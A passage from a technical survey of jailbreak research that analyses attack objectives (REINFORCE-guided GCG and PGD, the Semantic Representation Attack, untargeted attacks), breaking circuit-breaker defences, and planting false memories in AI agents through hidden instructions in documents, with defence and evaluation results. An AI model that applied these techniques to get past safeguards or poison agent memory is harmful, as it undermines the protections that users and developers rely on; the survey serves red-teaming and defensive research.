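With a graded judge, the equality holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that half of the answers scored 0.5 are acceptable. Otherwise the attack may select the wrong input. Suppose one input always gets a vague answer that scores 0.5 and is never acceptable, while another gets a perfect answer 40% of the time and a refusal otherwise. The first input has the higher average score, 0.5 against 0.4. This matters less in these experiments, because the judge nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1.

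#### Estimating the average

The attack estimates this average from a few sampled answers. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the fact that

$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The search therefore treats each sampled answer as a target and weights it by its score minus the average score of the other samples, which reduces noise. If the judge accepts one of four answers, the accepted one gets a weight of 1 and each rejected one gets −1/3. The search tries to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all the answers get the same score, these weights would be zero, so the search adds a small constant to make the answers less likely if they all failed and more likely if they all succeeded.

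On a model that refuses, accepted answers may be too rare to sample. If their combined probability is 0.001 and stays there, an attack of 500 steps with one random answer per step has only a 39% chance of seeing even one. The attack gets around this by using up to four answers that are mostly not random:

- a seed, usually the standard affirmative opening, extended by the model
- one answer sampled at a low temperature
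- the model's greedy answer
- the likeliest accepted answer found so far, if there is one

This makes the attack computationally feasible, but the weighted average is no longer an unbiased estimate of *P*(*A* | *x*), so the search optimizes only a rough approximation of the goal in the equality above. The ordinary GCG objective is the extreme case, in which the only "sample" is the fixed opening and its score is always 1.

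The attack still takes considerable computation. With a fixed opening, GCG computes the loss of one short text for each of hundreds of candidate suffixes. REINFORCE has to check up to three longer answers (it leaves out the random one at this stage), so it begins with their first 40 tokens and uses more only when the judge has accepted a shorter piece. Running the judge takes little computation by comparison. On Llama-3-8B, the attack did better than ordinary GCG at most time budgets, despite the extra work.

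#### Results against fixed targets

The main experiments used 200 HarmBench requests and changed only the objective. They covered two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD adjusts a continuous mixture of tokens and converts it back to text. The table shows attack success with the fixed opening, then with REINFORCE.

| Model | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 57% → 88% | 56% → 82% |
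| Gemma-1.1-7B | 63% → 87% | 54% → 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% → 56% | 17% → 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% → 73% | 57% → 69% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 86% → 95% | 87% → 94% |

REINFORCE did better in every cell, though the gain on Llama-2 with PGD was small. Each request got one trial, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The abstract of the REINFORCE paper reports that attack success rose from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama-3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The 2% covers all the requests, but the 50% covers only those on which an attack on the unprotected model had succeeded, with the harmful answers from that attack used as seeds. On all the requests, with the usual opening as the seed, success rose from 2% to 23%. If the smaller set was the 73% of requests in the table, a 50% success rate on it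 would mean at least about 36% overall. The defended model also tended to stutter late in its answers, so the success rate may overstate how useful some of them were. Openings selected by AdvPrefix, without REINFORCE, gave 14%. Attacks that targeted only the standard opening clearly made the defence look stronger than it was.

#### Where the gain came from

The experiments on Llama-3 measured how much each of the four kinds of answer contributed to the attack's success rate. The fixed opening alone gave 35%. Adding the random answer gave 36%, and also extending the opening gave 34%, so neither made a noticeable difference. Adding the accepted answer that the attack found along the way raised the rate to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

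Most of the benefit therefore came from two texts that the model had written itself. This makes the method similar to the dynamic attack, which also makes an acceptable answer more likely once the model has written one. But REINFORCE also makes failed answers less likely. This is very useful when the greedy answer is a refusal, which may be why including the greedy answer helped so much.

In one published run on Llama-3, the target changed during the attack. The loss of the seed opening fell at first. At step 7, the random answer was harmful, and the attack kept it as a target. At step 17, the greedy answer became harmful too, and the seed's loss started to rise again. The seed had helped start the search, but the search ended at a different answer. An attack with the seed as its fixed target would have counted the rising loss as a step backwards.

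Another comparison separated the effect of the gradient from the effect of how candidate suffixes are chosen. Using REINFORCE only to choose among random replacements beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Scoring candidates well seems to matter more than having the right gradient.

#### Dependence on the judge

The GCG experiments used the HarmBench judge both to guide the search and to score the results, the same circularity as in the tests of AdvPrefix and the dynamic attack. Any answer the judge wrongly accepts is in the class *A*, so the objective rewards making that answer more likely.

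The PGD experiments used a HarmBench judge built on Mistral-7B to guide the search and the usual HarmBench judge to score the results. REINFORCE still improved on the fixed opening for every model. An unrelated judge would have been a stronger check, because the developers of HarmBench made both judges for the same task. The paper also prints randomly chosen answers and reports no systematic problem in them, which is reassuring but is not a quantitative check.

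The objective averages over sampled answers, but the reported success rate is based only on the greedy one, so an input could pass even if most sampled answers to it were refusals. Judging a few dozen samples per input would have estimated *P*(*A* | *x*) directly.

### The Semantic Representation Attack

An accepted class usually contains answers that disagree with each other, because a judge only asks whether an answer is good enough. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, set out to aim at something narrower, the set of answers that share one meaning. They write Φ for the meaning, 𝓡(*y*) for the meaning of an answer *y*, and 𝒴<sub>Φ</sub> for all the answers with 𝓡(*y*) = Φ. The attack should find

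$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_{\Phi}} p(y \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(y \mid x^{*}) > \delta \;\text{ for every } y \in \mathcal{Y}_{\Phi}$$

The sum is the probability of a meaning, as Kuhn and colleagues defined it. The added condition, that every wording must have a probability above a fixed *δ*, limits a meaning to at most 1/*δ* wordings, because the probabilities of complete answers can't add up to more than 1. With *δ* at 0.01, the limit is 100 wordings, but most meanings have far more, including clumsy ones that no model would ever write. It also isn't clear why an attacker would want every wording to be likely, since one very likely wording is enough.

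#### The coherence theorem

Lian and colleagues claim that natural-sounding inputs spread probability over all the wordings of a meaning. In words, their theorem says that if the input and one suitable answer together have a low perplexity, then any other answer with the same meaning is also reasonably likely. In symbols, let *c* be the whole input, *y*₁ and *y*₂ two answers with the same meaning, and *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂ the same answers cut to the length of the shorter one. If the perplexity of *c* followed by *y*₁ is below *τ*, then

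$$p(\hat{y}_2 \mid c) > \frac{\delta}{D(\hat{y}_1 \,\|\, \hat{y}_2) + \epsilon}$$

where *ε* is a small constant and *δ* is a lower bound on the probability of *y*₁ that follows from *τ*.

Everything depends on *D*. The theorem calls it a distance between the two sequences, which suggests that it measures how different they are in wording or meaning. The proof defines it as

$$D(\hat{y}_1 \,\|\, \hat{y}_2) = \log p(\hat{y}_1 \mid c) - \log p(\hat{y}_2 \mid c)$$

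This is just the difference between the two target losses. Rearranging the definition gives

$$p(\hat{y}_2 \mid c) = p(\hat{y}_1 \mid c)\, e^{-D} > \delta e^{-D}$$

The sound part of the proof thus shows only that a text is likely if its probability is similar to that of another likely text. It doesn't use the assumption that the two texts have the same meaning, so every step would still hold if "The library has shorter hours on Monday" replaced one of the "closed" sentences.

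The published bound goes further than this, and it is wrong. The proof gets from *e*<sup>*D*</sup> to *D* + *ε* in two steps that no single value of *D* justifies. It replaces the exponential with 1 + *D* + *ε*, which is accurate only when *D* is close to zero, and then drops the 1, which is reasonable only when *D* is large.

The library sentences show the error. "The library isn't open on Monday" has a probability of 0.008 and "The library is closed on Monday" has a probability of 0.001, so *D* is 2.08. If *τ* is just above the actual perplexity, *δ* can be 0.007. The theorem then implies that the second sentence has a probability above 0.007 / 2.08, or about 0.0034, which is more than three times its real value. The correct bound is 0.007 / 8, or about 0.0009, which the second sentence does satisfy.

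The claim about natural inputs could still be true empirically, but only if *D* is small for wordings with the same meaning whenever the input reads naturally. Lian and colleagues say they expect this, but their proof doesn't establish it. In the comparisons of multiple-choice options described earlier, a paraphrase could easily change the log-likelihood by 1.5 or more.

They also give examples in which inputs built to elicit an answer beginning with "Sure" got answers beginning with "Certainly", and vice versa. The examples cover only six answers to one request, with no comparison to unnatural inputs. They show that an input can elicit a wording it was not built for, but Zou and colleagues' gibberish suffixes might do the same.

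#### One answer at a time

In their method, Lian and colleagues use the theorem to replace the sum over wordings with the probability of a single "representative" answer *y*\*, subject to a limit on perplexity. This is the ordinary single-target objective with an added requirement that the text be natural.

The search differs from both versions. It starts with an empty suffix and extends it with tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. If a token needs a probability above one in ten, for example, fewer than ten tokens can qualify, so the number of branches stays manageable. For each suffix, the program checks whether an answer has a high enough probability and whether a judge accepts it. The search stops when it finds a suffix with an answer that meets both conditions.

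The probability condition is weak. With the same threshold of one in ten per token, a ten-token answer passes if its probability is above one in ten billion, so in practice the result depends on the judge. As the algorithm is written, any accepted answer will do, so nobody has to fix the wording in advance. The program looks for one acceptable answer among many attempts and never adds up the probabilities of several wordings.

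In some published examples, the suffix contains the beginning of an answer, and the model continues it. In these cases the attack still produces a specific opening, but in the input instead of the output.

The judge is the HarmBench classifier that REINFORCE used. It receives the original request, without the suffix, and the model's answer, and outputs yes or no. Lian and colleagues take a yes to mean 𝓡(*y*) = Φ. Leaving out the suffix is a good choice, because a suffix that changes the subject then can't make an irrelevant answer look relevant. However, a yes-or-no verdict can't identify a single meaning. If the request is "When does the library open on Monday?", a judge that only checks for compliance will accept both "at nine" and "at noon", so the attack treats two contradictory answers as having the same meaning. The class is every answer the judge classifies as compliant, which is the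 class *A* again.

#### What the attack achieved

The attack succeeded on an average of 89.41% of HarmBench requests across 18 open models, and reached 100% on 11 of them. The next best method, AutoDAN, averaged 71.60%, and GCG averaged 69.79%. The search stopped when a judge accepted an answer, and the same judge scored the final answers. HarmBench reports that this judge agreed with people about 93% of the time. Because the search can try up to 25,000 candidates and needs only one acceptance, some of the counted successes may be the judge's mistakes.

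Even without an attack, the plain request succeeded 43% of the time on average, and more than 60% of the time on six of the models. The new attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on 15 models, but on the other three its success rate was 45% (Llama-3.1-8B), 42% (R2D2) and 30% (Llama-2-7B). Older attacks did better on two of those three. GCG succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama-2, and TAP, which uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, succeeded on 77% of requests to R2D2. Lian and colleagues report that a longer search raised the new attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 to over 80%.

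The suffixes read much more naturally than GCG's and transferred well. In one test, suffixes that each took 15 seconds to build on Vicuna-7B succeeded 84% of the time on Vicuna-13B, compared with 28% for AutoDAN. Lian and colleagues attribute this to aiming at meaning, but they changed the target and the search together. Ordinary phrases might transfer well whatever the target was. A fair test would compare these results with those from the same search aimed at a fixed opening.

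#### The 2026 extension

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, keep the definition and restate the coherence theorem with the same bound. They make three changes to the method:

- The search can extend the suffix by several tokens at once.
- A second model, Vicuna-7B, can propose the tokens and supply the probabilities. Llama-2 concentrates its predictions on very few tokens, so a search that relies on them soon runs out of options.
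- A list of refusal phrases screens the answers before the HarmBench judge sees them.

The second change takes the attack further from its definition, because when Vicuna supplies the probabilities, the condition on the answer no longer measures how likely the attacked model is to produce it. The screening also changes the class, because it can exclude an answer that apologises and then complies. In the REINFORCE experiments, some models gave such answers, refusing in their first sentences and providing the content later.

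The extension adds a theorem on transfer, which limits how much the probability of a meaning can differ between two models. The difference is at most the sum of two terms, one that grows with the perplexity limit and one for the distance between the models. The theorem doesn't include a value for either term. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if the terms add up to less than 1.

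Lian and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models. The set of models, the search and the acceptance test all changed between the 89.41% result and this one, so the increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### An attack with no textual target

*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (October 2025) also does without a prescribed answer. It maximises the probability, according to a judge model, that the answer is unsafe. The path from the input through the generated text to the judge isn't differentiable, so the attack first searches for an answer that the judge classifies as unsafe, and then for an input that produces it. The second search therefore has a target, but one chosen by the program. If the judge scores only safety, the class also includes unsafe answers to different questions.

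### Where the boundary runs

These methods differ less in how they add up probabilities than in which answers they admit.

| Method | An answer belongs to the class if | What can slip in |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | its words score high one by one | negations, word lists, ungrammatical text |
| REINFORCE | the HarmBench judge accepts it | anything the judge accepts by mistake; contradictory answers |
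| Semantic Representation Attack | the same judge accepts it | the same |
| 2026 extension | it contains no listed refusal phrase and the same judge accepts it | the same, but it may also exclude good answers that begin with an apology |
| Untargeted attack | a judge considers it unsafe | unsafe answers to a different question |

The HarmBench criteria, as Lian and colleagues summarise them, require a clear and substantial instance of the harmful behaviour, not just a discussion of it. For code, they require an actual implementation. None of the listed criteria requires the content to be correct. The criteria are reasonable for testing whether a model will comply with a request at all, but too broad for testing whether someone can make the model assert a particular false statement.

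Widening the class can make a target easier to reach by admitting answers with the wrong meaning, and this gain can be mistaken for the benefit of accepting many wordings of the right one. In the library example, the three "closed" sentences have a combined probability of 0.013 and a loss of 4.34. If the judge checks only whether the answer gives information about Monday's hours, it will also accept "The library has shorter hours on Monday". This raises the probability of the class to 0.213, about 16 times as high, and lowers its loss to 1.55, but the whole increase comes from an answer with the wrong meaning. A search that maximises the class probability will also concentrate on that answer, which holds 94% of the total.

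The wider class is more practical for a method that samples, because the tester would need an average of about 77 random answers to see one from the narrow class and about five to see one from the wide class. A strict judge rejects nearly every answer at the start, which leaves little feedback to guide the search.

The REINFORCE objective does not require a lenient judge, and the paper suggests replacing the score to test other properties, such as factual accuracy. A tester could use a classifier that checks whether the answer and "The library is closed on Monday" entail each other. The objective would then be the probability of one meaning, which is what the Semantic Representation Attack was meant to maximise. The tester could seed the search with a faithful sentence, much as the REINFORCE attack used harmful answers from the unprotected Llama-3.

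## Paraphrased goals in the memory of AI agents

In the attacks described so far, a target was easy if the model was likely to write it. When the target is a note that an AI assistant keeps about its user, the assistant must also retrieve the note in a later conversation, and some wordings are easier to retrieve than others. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reword their targets to make them easier to retrieve. They use a language model to check that the new wording keeps the meaning, but their published examples suggest that the check is lenient.

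### How an assistant remembers

Many assistants store short statements about the user, such as "The user is a vegetarian", and read them in later conversations. Agents, which are assistants that can also take actions such as editing files, do the same. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a two-step process in which the system writes to its memory after a session and retrieves from it before the next one. The assistant decides what to write in some products, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and takes notes.

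The simplest retrieval method is to show the assistant every stored entry, so an entry's wording has no effect on whether it is retrieved. Other systems use a second language model to pick the relevant entries, or retrieve the *k* entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's message.

Two paraphrases can get different vectors because an encoder's output depends on vocabulary, style and level of detail as well as meaning. "The user is a vegetarian" and "The user wants dinner recipes without meat" overlap in meaning, but the second is probably closer to the message "What should I cook tonight?" This difference matters only for entries near the cut-off, because the system retrieves only the *k* closest entries. The difference also depends on the encoder. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three encoders and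 finds that changing the encoder changes which memories the system retrieves.

### Three conditions for success

Pulipaka and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains a hidden instruction to save a false statement about the user. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attack succeeds if the assistant stores the statement, retrieves it later and acts on it:

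$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

For Kimi-K2.6, in conversations related to the planted statement, the three rates were 99.0%, 94.9% and 73.4%, which gives 69.0%.

The attacker writes both the instruction to save and the statement to be saved, which the study calls the goal. Across five styles of instruction, the average storage rate ranged from 3% to 96% on Kimi-K2.6 and from 3% to 98% on GPT-5.4. Rewording the goal is meant to raise the second factor, retrieval.

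### Rewording a goal for retrieval

A language model proposes paraphrases of each goal over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones scored well. An encoder scores each paraphrase by its average similarity to a set of messages that a user might send on the subject. A second language model rejects paraphrases that change the intended preference, fact, constraint or behaviour. The best-scoring paraphrase that passes becomes the new goal, or the original stays if none passes.

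*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses nearly the same average to describe the general aim of attacks on memory. It distinguishes attacks that resemble typical messages, as these paraphrases do, from attacks that rely on a special trigger phrase. *MemPoison* (2026) uses a trigger phrase and shapes the texts containing it so that their vectors lie close together.

The average favours general statements. If *v* stands for a vector scaled to length 1, *m* for the paraphrase and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the messages, then

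$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_m \cdot v_{q_i} = v_m \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{q_i}\right)$$

The score therefore depends only on the average of the message vectors. The subject that the messages share has a large effect on this average, while details that appear in only one message have little. A statement about the subject as a whole can easily outscore a precise statement about one part of it.

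### How a broader entry matches more and asserts more

The example below uses a harmless entry about where a user likes to read. The similarities are invented, and an entry must score above 0.50 to be retrieved.

| Stored entry | "Where in the library can I read?" | "Where could I work today?" | "Where should I meet a friend?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user likes to read in the library's ground-floor room | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
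| The user enjoys reading in the room on the library's ground floor | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| For reading, working or meeting friends, the user likes ground-floor rooms, such as the one in the library | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The second entry is a true paraphrase with a slightly higher average, but the assistant still retrieves it for only one of the three messages. The assistant retrieves the third entry for all three, even though it is the worst match for the first message. The third entry also adds a claim that the original doesn't imply, that the user wants a ground-floor room for working and for meeting friends. An assistant that relied on it might book the wrong café table.

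If two statements are equivalent only when each entails the other, the third entry is not equivalent to the original. It still roughly implies that the user likes to read in the library's room, but it adds content that the original doesn't imply. The earlier change from "closed" to "shorter hours", by contrast, lost the intended content. An attacker may not mind the addition, because the assistant still stores what the attacker wanted. For a tester, though, the higher retrieval rate is for a different claim with more content than the original.

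*Hidden in Memory* lists three strategies that successful paraphrases typically use: adding near-synonyms, expanding a narrow statement into a fuller account, and imitating the way users talk. All three apply to the goals themselves, not just to the instruction around them. Near-synonyms often preserve a goal's meaning, but expansion usually changes it, because it involves, as the paper describes it, naming further people, stages, documents or next steps, each of which can add a claim.

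The paper prints four original goals beside their rewordings, and none of the pairs is strictly equivalent:

- One original says that the user finds a game store's refund policy deliberately confusing and thinks it rarely honours valid requests. The rewording drops the claim that the confusion is deliberate, changes "rarely honours" to "often rejects", and adds that the user wants better rules. Neither version entails the other.
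- A lasting preference about one type of letter becomes a request about a single set of papers, and covers the accompanying documents too.
- A requirement to include a study's experimental parameters grows to include its logs and other records.
- A definite statement about the user's private plans becomes an impression of what "someone" seems to be planning.

These rewordings presumably passed the filter, since the procedure keeps the original wording when no paraphrase passes. The filter evidently accepts statements with roughly the same purpose, a looser standard than the "semantic equivalence" the paper mentions. Four examples are too few to show how common such changes are, and Pulipaka and colleagues don't report how many paraphrases the filter rejected or whether people agreed with its decisions.

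### What the study measured

The May 2026 study tested six models that were recent at the time: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It paired 700 goals with documents such as news articles, court cases and code. Of the goals, 500 concerned conversation and covered opinions about brands, political views and invented personal details. The other 200 concerned agents' actions, such as leaking data or quietly corrupting work. The table gives the lowest and highest rate among the six models.

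| Measure | Conversation goals | Agent goals |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, when the assistant writes its own memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Stored, when a separate program writes it | 14–86% | 5.5–83% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used after retrieval, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Used after retrieval, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |

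Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest storage rate in every case. When the later request was related, combining the stages for five of the models gave success rates of 41% to 74% for conversation goals and 3% to 66% for agent goals. For unrelated requests, the highest rate was 5%.

Pulipaka and colleagues don't compare reworded goals with the originals at any stage, so their results show that the attack works but not that rewording helped. The retrieval rates in the table come from a language model that picked relevant entries, whereas the rewording was designed for retrieval by embedding similarity.

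A separate test retrieved entries by embedding similarity, using a different encoder from the one that had ranked the paraphrases. This is a fair way to check that the wording doesn't suit only one encoder. For related requests, the system retrieved conversation goals from a memory of 40 to 60 entries 97% to 99% of the time when it took the top 15 entries, and 90% to 92% when it took the top five.

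For unrelated requests, the reworded conversation goals were in the top 15 34% to 44% of the time and in the top five 3% to 6% of the time. An entry picked at random from such a memory would be in the top 15 about 25% to 38% of the time and in the top five about 8% to 13%. The reworded goals thus did little better than chance at reaching the top 15 and worse than chance at reaching the top five. Broadening the goals may have helped them match requests on their own subject, but it didn't make them match every request.

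Agent goals were retrieved at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between agent requests and the planted goals. The make-up of the memory probably contributed too. The harmless entries were ordinary facts about users, so a planted entry about office work may have been the nearest match to almost any office task. The original, narrower wording might have been retrieved just as often.

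The wording may change before retrieval. Models rarely store a statement word for word, so for the main retrieval tests Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the goals, then used its own paraphrases. If a model refused, they used another model's version. A model that shortens a statement to its central fact could undo the broadening, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often shortened entries this way when users made ordinary requests to remember something. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent's chance of retrieving a planted entry depends on whether it summarises entries, merges them or deletes old ones.

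### Which meaning do the judges check?

After the filter, two more judges check whether the stored entry has the same core intent as the goal and whether the assistant's later behaviour reflects it, respectively. If they use the reworded goal instead of the original, neither can detect what the rewording changed.

The study's format required every original conversation goal to begin with "The user", but several of the printed dataset examples begin differently and look like reworded goals. If the rewording added a claim, an attack could count as a success when the assistant acts only on that claim and does nothing the original goal asked for.

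The scoring makes this more likely, because one mild sign of influence is enough to count a conversation as influenced. On GPT-5.4, the judge found some influence in 21% of conversations and clear influence in 16%. A broader entry gives the judge more claims to match with the answer.

A direct test would place three versions of each goal in otherwise identical memories: the original, a paraphrase that passes a strict test of mutual entailment, and the broadened version. The requests should differ from those used to rank the paraphrases, and the judge should compare the assistant's behaviour with the original goal. The difference between the first two versions would measure the benefit of rewording the goal, and the difference between the last two would measure the benefit of broadening it. Repeating the test with the models' own stored paraphrases would show how much of each benefit remains.

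### Defences

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change what the assistant reads. Two add a warning to its standing instructions, either a simple one or one improved by an automatic search. The third marks the document as untrusted and adds a reminder after it. The fourth combines this marking with the simple warning. Each cell gives the storage rate for conversation goals under the ordinary attack, then under a version developed with a defence in place.

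| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple warning | 97 / 93% | 95 / 90% | 21 / 7% | 0 / 0% | 87 / 99% | 89 / 97% |
| Improved warning | 0 / 3% | 1 / 15% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 6 / 65% | 0 / 25% |
| Marked document | 70 / 84% | 5 / 5% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 5 / 3% | 79 / 67% |
| Marking and simple warning | 16 / 26% | 2 / 3% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 3 / 3% | 68 / 56% |

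No defence worked on every model. The improved warning came closest against the ordinary attack, but it let through 65% of the adapted attacks on Kimi-K2.6. The adapted attack was a single template designed for marked documents, so one designed against the improved warning might succeed more often. Neither warning interfered much with normal use, since every model still saved something in at least 98% of cases when users asked it to remember a fact.

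Detection looked more promising. The best of five models that scanned documents for hidden instructions caught at least 99.9% of them and raised no false alarms, although the test used 20 fixed templates rather than an attack built to evade the scanner. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity also did well, but they need access to the model's internals. When comparing a poisoned document with a clean one, the best classifier ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious in 93% to 99% of pairs.

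All of these defences are designed to stop the assistant from storing the entry, but the rewording is meant to help the attack after storage. The retrieval method can limit that help. When a language model picked the entries, retrieval of agent goals for unrelated requests fell from at least 98% to less than 20%. This method made little difference for related requests, where the attack does most of its damage.

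Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test two defenses, letting users review and delete memory entries and recording where each entry came from. Recording the source would be especially useful against rewording, because it would show that an entry came from a document and not from the user, however closely the paraphrase matched the user's next request.

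## Measuring whether the meaning survived

A single success rate merges whether the reworded target keeps the intended meaning (*target fidelity*) with whether the model's final answer keeps it (*answer fidelity*).

Either the target or the full answer can convey the intended meaning without the other doing so. A model may write "The library is closed on Monday", exactly as the tester wanted, and then add that it was joking. Or the tester may settle for the weaker target "The library has shorter hours on Monday", and the model may restore the intended meaning by continuing "because it doesn't open at all". A judge that only checks whether the answer contains the target counts both as successes, even though the first answer wouldn't convince a reader that the library is closed.

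Whether it matters more to check the target or the answer depends on how much of the answer the target fixes. If the target is only the opening of an answer, a tester can check little in advance beyond whether it names the right topic, so only checking the answer's fidelity can establish whether the attack worked. If the target is a full sentence, checking it in advance prevents most failures and takes less work, because the tester checks each target once instead of every answer.

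### Four tests of a reworded target

Each of the usual tests of equivalence has a typical mistake. The first three pairs below are invented.

| Test | Text A | Text B | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The library is open on Monday | The library is not open on Monday | accepts a reversed meaning because almost every word matches |
| Mutual entailment | The library opens at nine | At nine | rejects a good answer if the classifier doesn't see the question |
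| Judge model | The user likes reading in the library | The user likes reading in libraries and cafés | accepts a broader claim that serves the same purpose |
| Human rating | Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | accepts the pair if the question is whether they are "similar" |

Embedding similarity has the most serious fault, because a stricter threshold doesn't fix it. The contradictory answers in Hoche and colleagues' study had an average similarity of 0.91, and a true paraphrase in very different words can easily score lower. Any threshold high enough to exclude the contradictions will therefore exclude good paraphrases too. Embedding similarity is still useful for discarding texts on a different subject.

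Mutual entailment, which requires each text to follow from the other, suits the problem better. "Open" and "not open" fail this test because they contradict each other. Checking both directions also catches content that the rewording has dropped or added. The tester should attach the question to both texts, so that a short answer such as "At nine" becomes a complete statement. The classifier that judges entailment can still be wrong, and hedges such as "might" are likely to cause errors.

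A judge model can take the question and the tester's purpose into account, but its standard for "the same" may be loose, as with the same-meaning filter for planted memories, and its verdicts can be hard to interpret. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) split 322 answers into steps while keeping the original wording. A judge model then compared the steps with the full answers and rated 91% of them equivalent. In the other 9%, either the splitting lost something or the judge was wrong, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

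Human raters also make mistakes, partly because of how researchers phrase the question. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the source of the altered line of Shakespeare, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that raters asked whether two sentences are similar may say yes when only a few words differ. The paper recommends asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4.

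### How success fell when the meaning test became stricter

Morris and colleagues applied this standard to attacks on text classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. The attacks reworded the input rather than the target, replacing words with supposed synonyms until the label changed. One of them, TextFooler, turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and most readers would also judge the new phrase negative.

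TextFooler required a minimum embedding similarity, but its rewordings still got an average rating of 3.28 for preserving the meaning. Those of another leading attack, GeneticAttack, got 2.70. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method and used human ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between whole passages to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. All the classifiers attacked were versions of BERT, an older language model.

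| Texts | Success with the original limits | Success with the stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The grammar checker caused little of the fall in the attack's success rate. On the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, removing it raised the rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing the limit on passages raised it to 28.7%, and removing the limit on swapped words raised it to 52.9%.

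The stricter limits brought the average rating to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three sets that people rated, so one set still fell just short of the standard. Even with an average near 4, some rewordings may have changed the meaning. But limits this strict must also reject many good synonyms, so an attack with a perfect test of meaning might succeed more often than the last column shows.

The loose limits had also misled researchers about which search was better. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the two attacks differed in both their search and their test of meaning. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it queried the classifier more than 40 times as often. A comparison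 of two targets can mislead in the same way if one has to pass a weaker test of meaning.

### Answers that can be marked right or wrong

Answer fidelity is harder to measure because harmful requests rarely have known correct answers. Even an expert may struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They could then jailbreak the models and check whether their answers were correct.

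The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on a subject, and trained others further on examples of refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and had another model rewrite school maths problems to mention bombs or drugs while keeping the same numbers and logic. Because the new wording might have made the problems harder, they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Haiku solved the harmless version.

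The five benchmarks were multiple-choice biology questions, school maths problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH), and the two rewritten sets, EvilMath and UnicornMath. The other models were Llama-3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Before any attack, the 70B model refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems under the standing instruction and 95.5% after the extra training.

The eight attacks covered most of the common types:

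- a counter-instruction that tells the model to answer after all
- further training that undoes the refusals
- many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance
- GCG and AutoDAN, which search for a prompt that elicits an affirmative opening
- MultiJail, which translates the question into another language
- PAIR and TAP, which use a second model to rewrite the prompt until the attack works

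Nikolić and colleagues separate getting an answer from getting a correct one. If *U*₀ is the accuracy of the original model, which doesn't refuse, then

$$\text{success} = P(\text{not refused}), \qquad U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not refused}), \qquad \text{tax} = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys. (At one point, the paper's text defines success as a correct answer in the right format, which would make *U* equal to 1 by definition. The formulas are evidently what the authors meant.)

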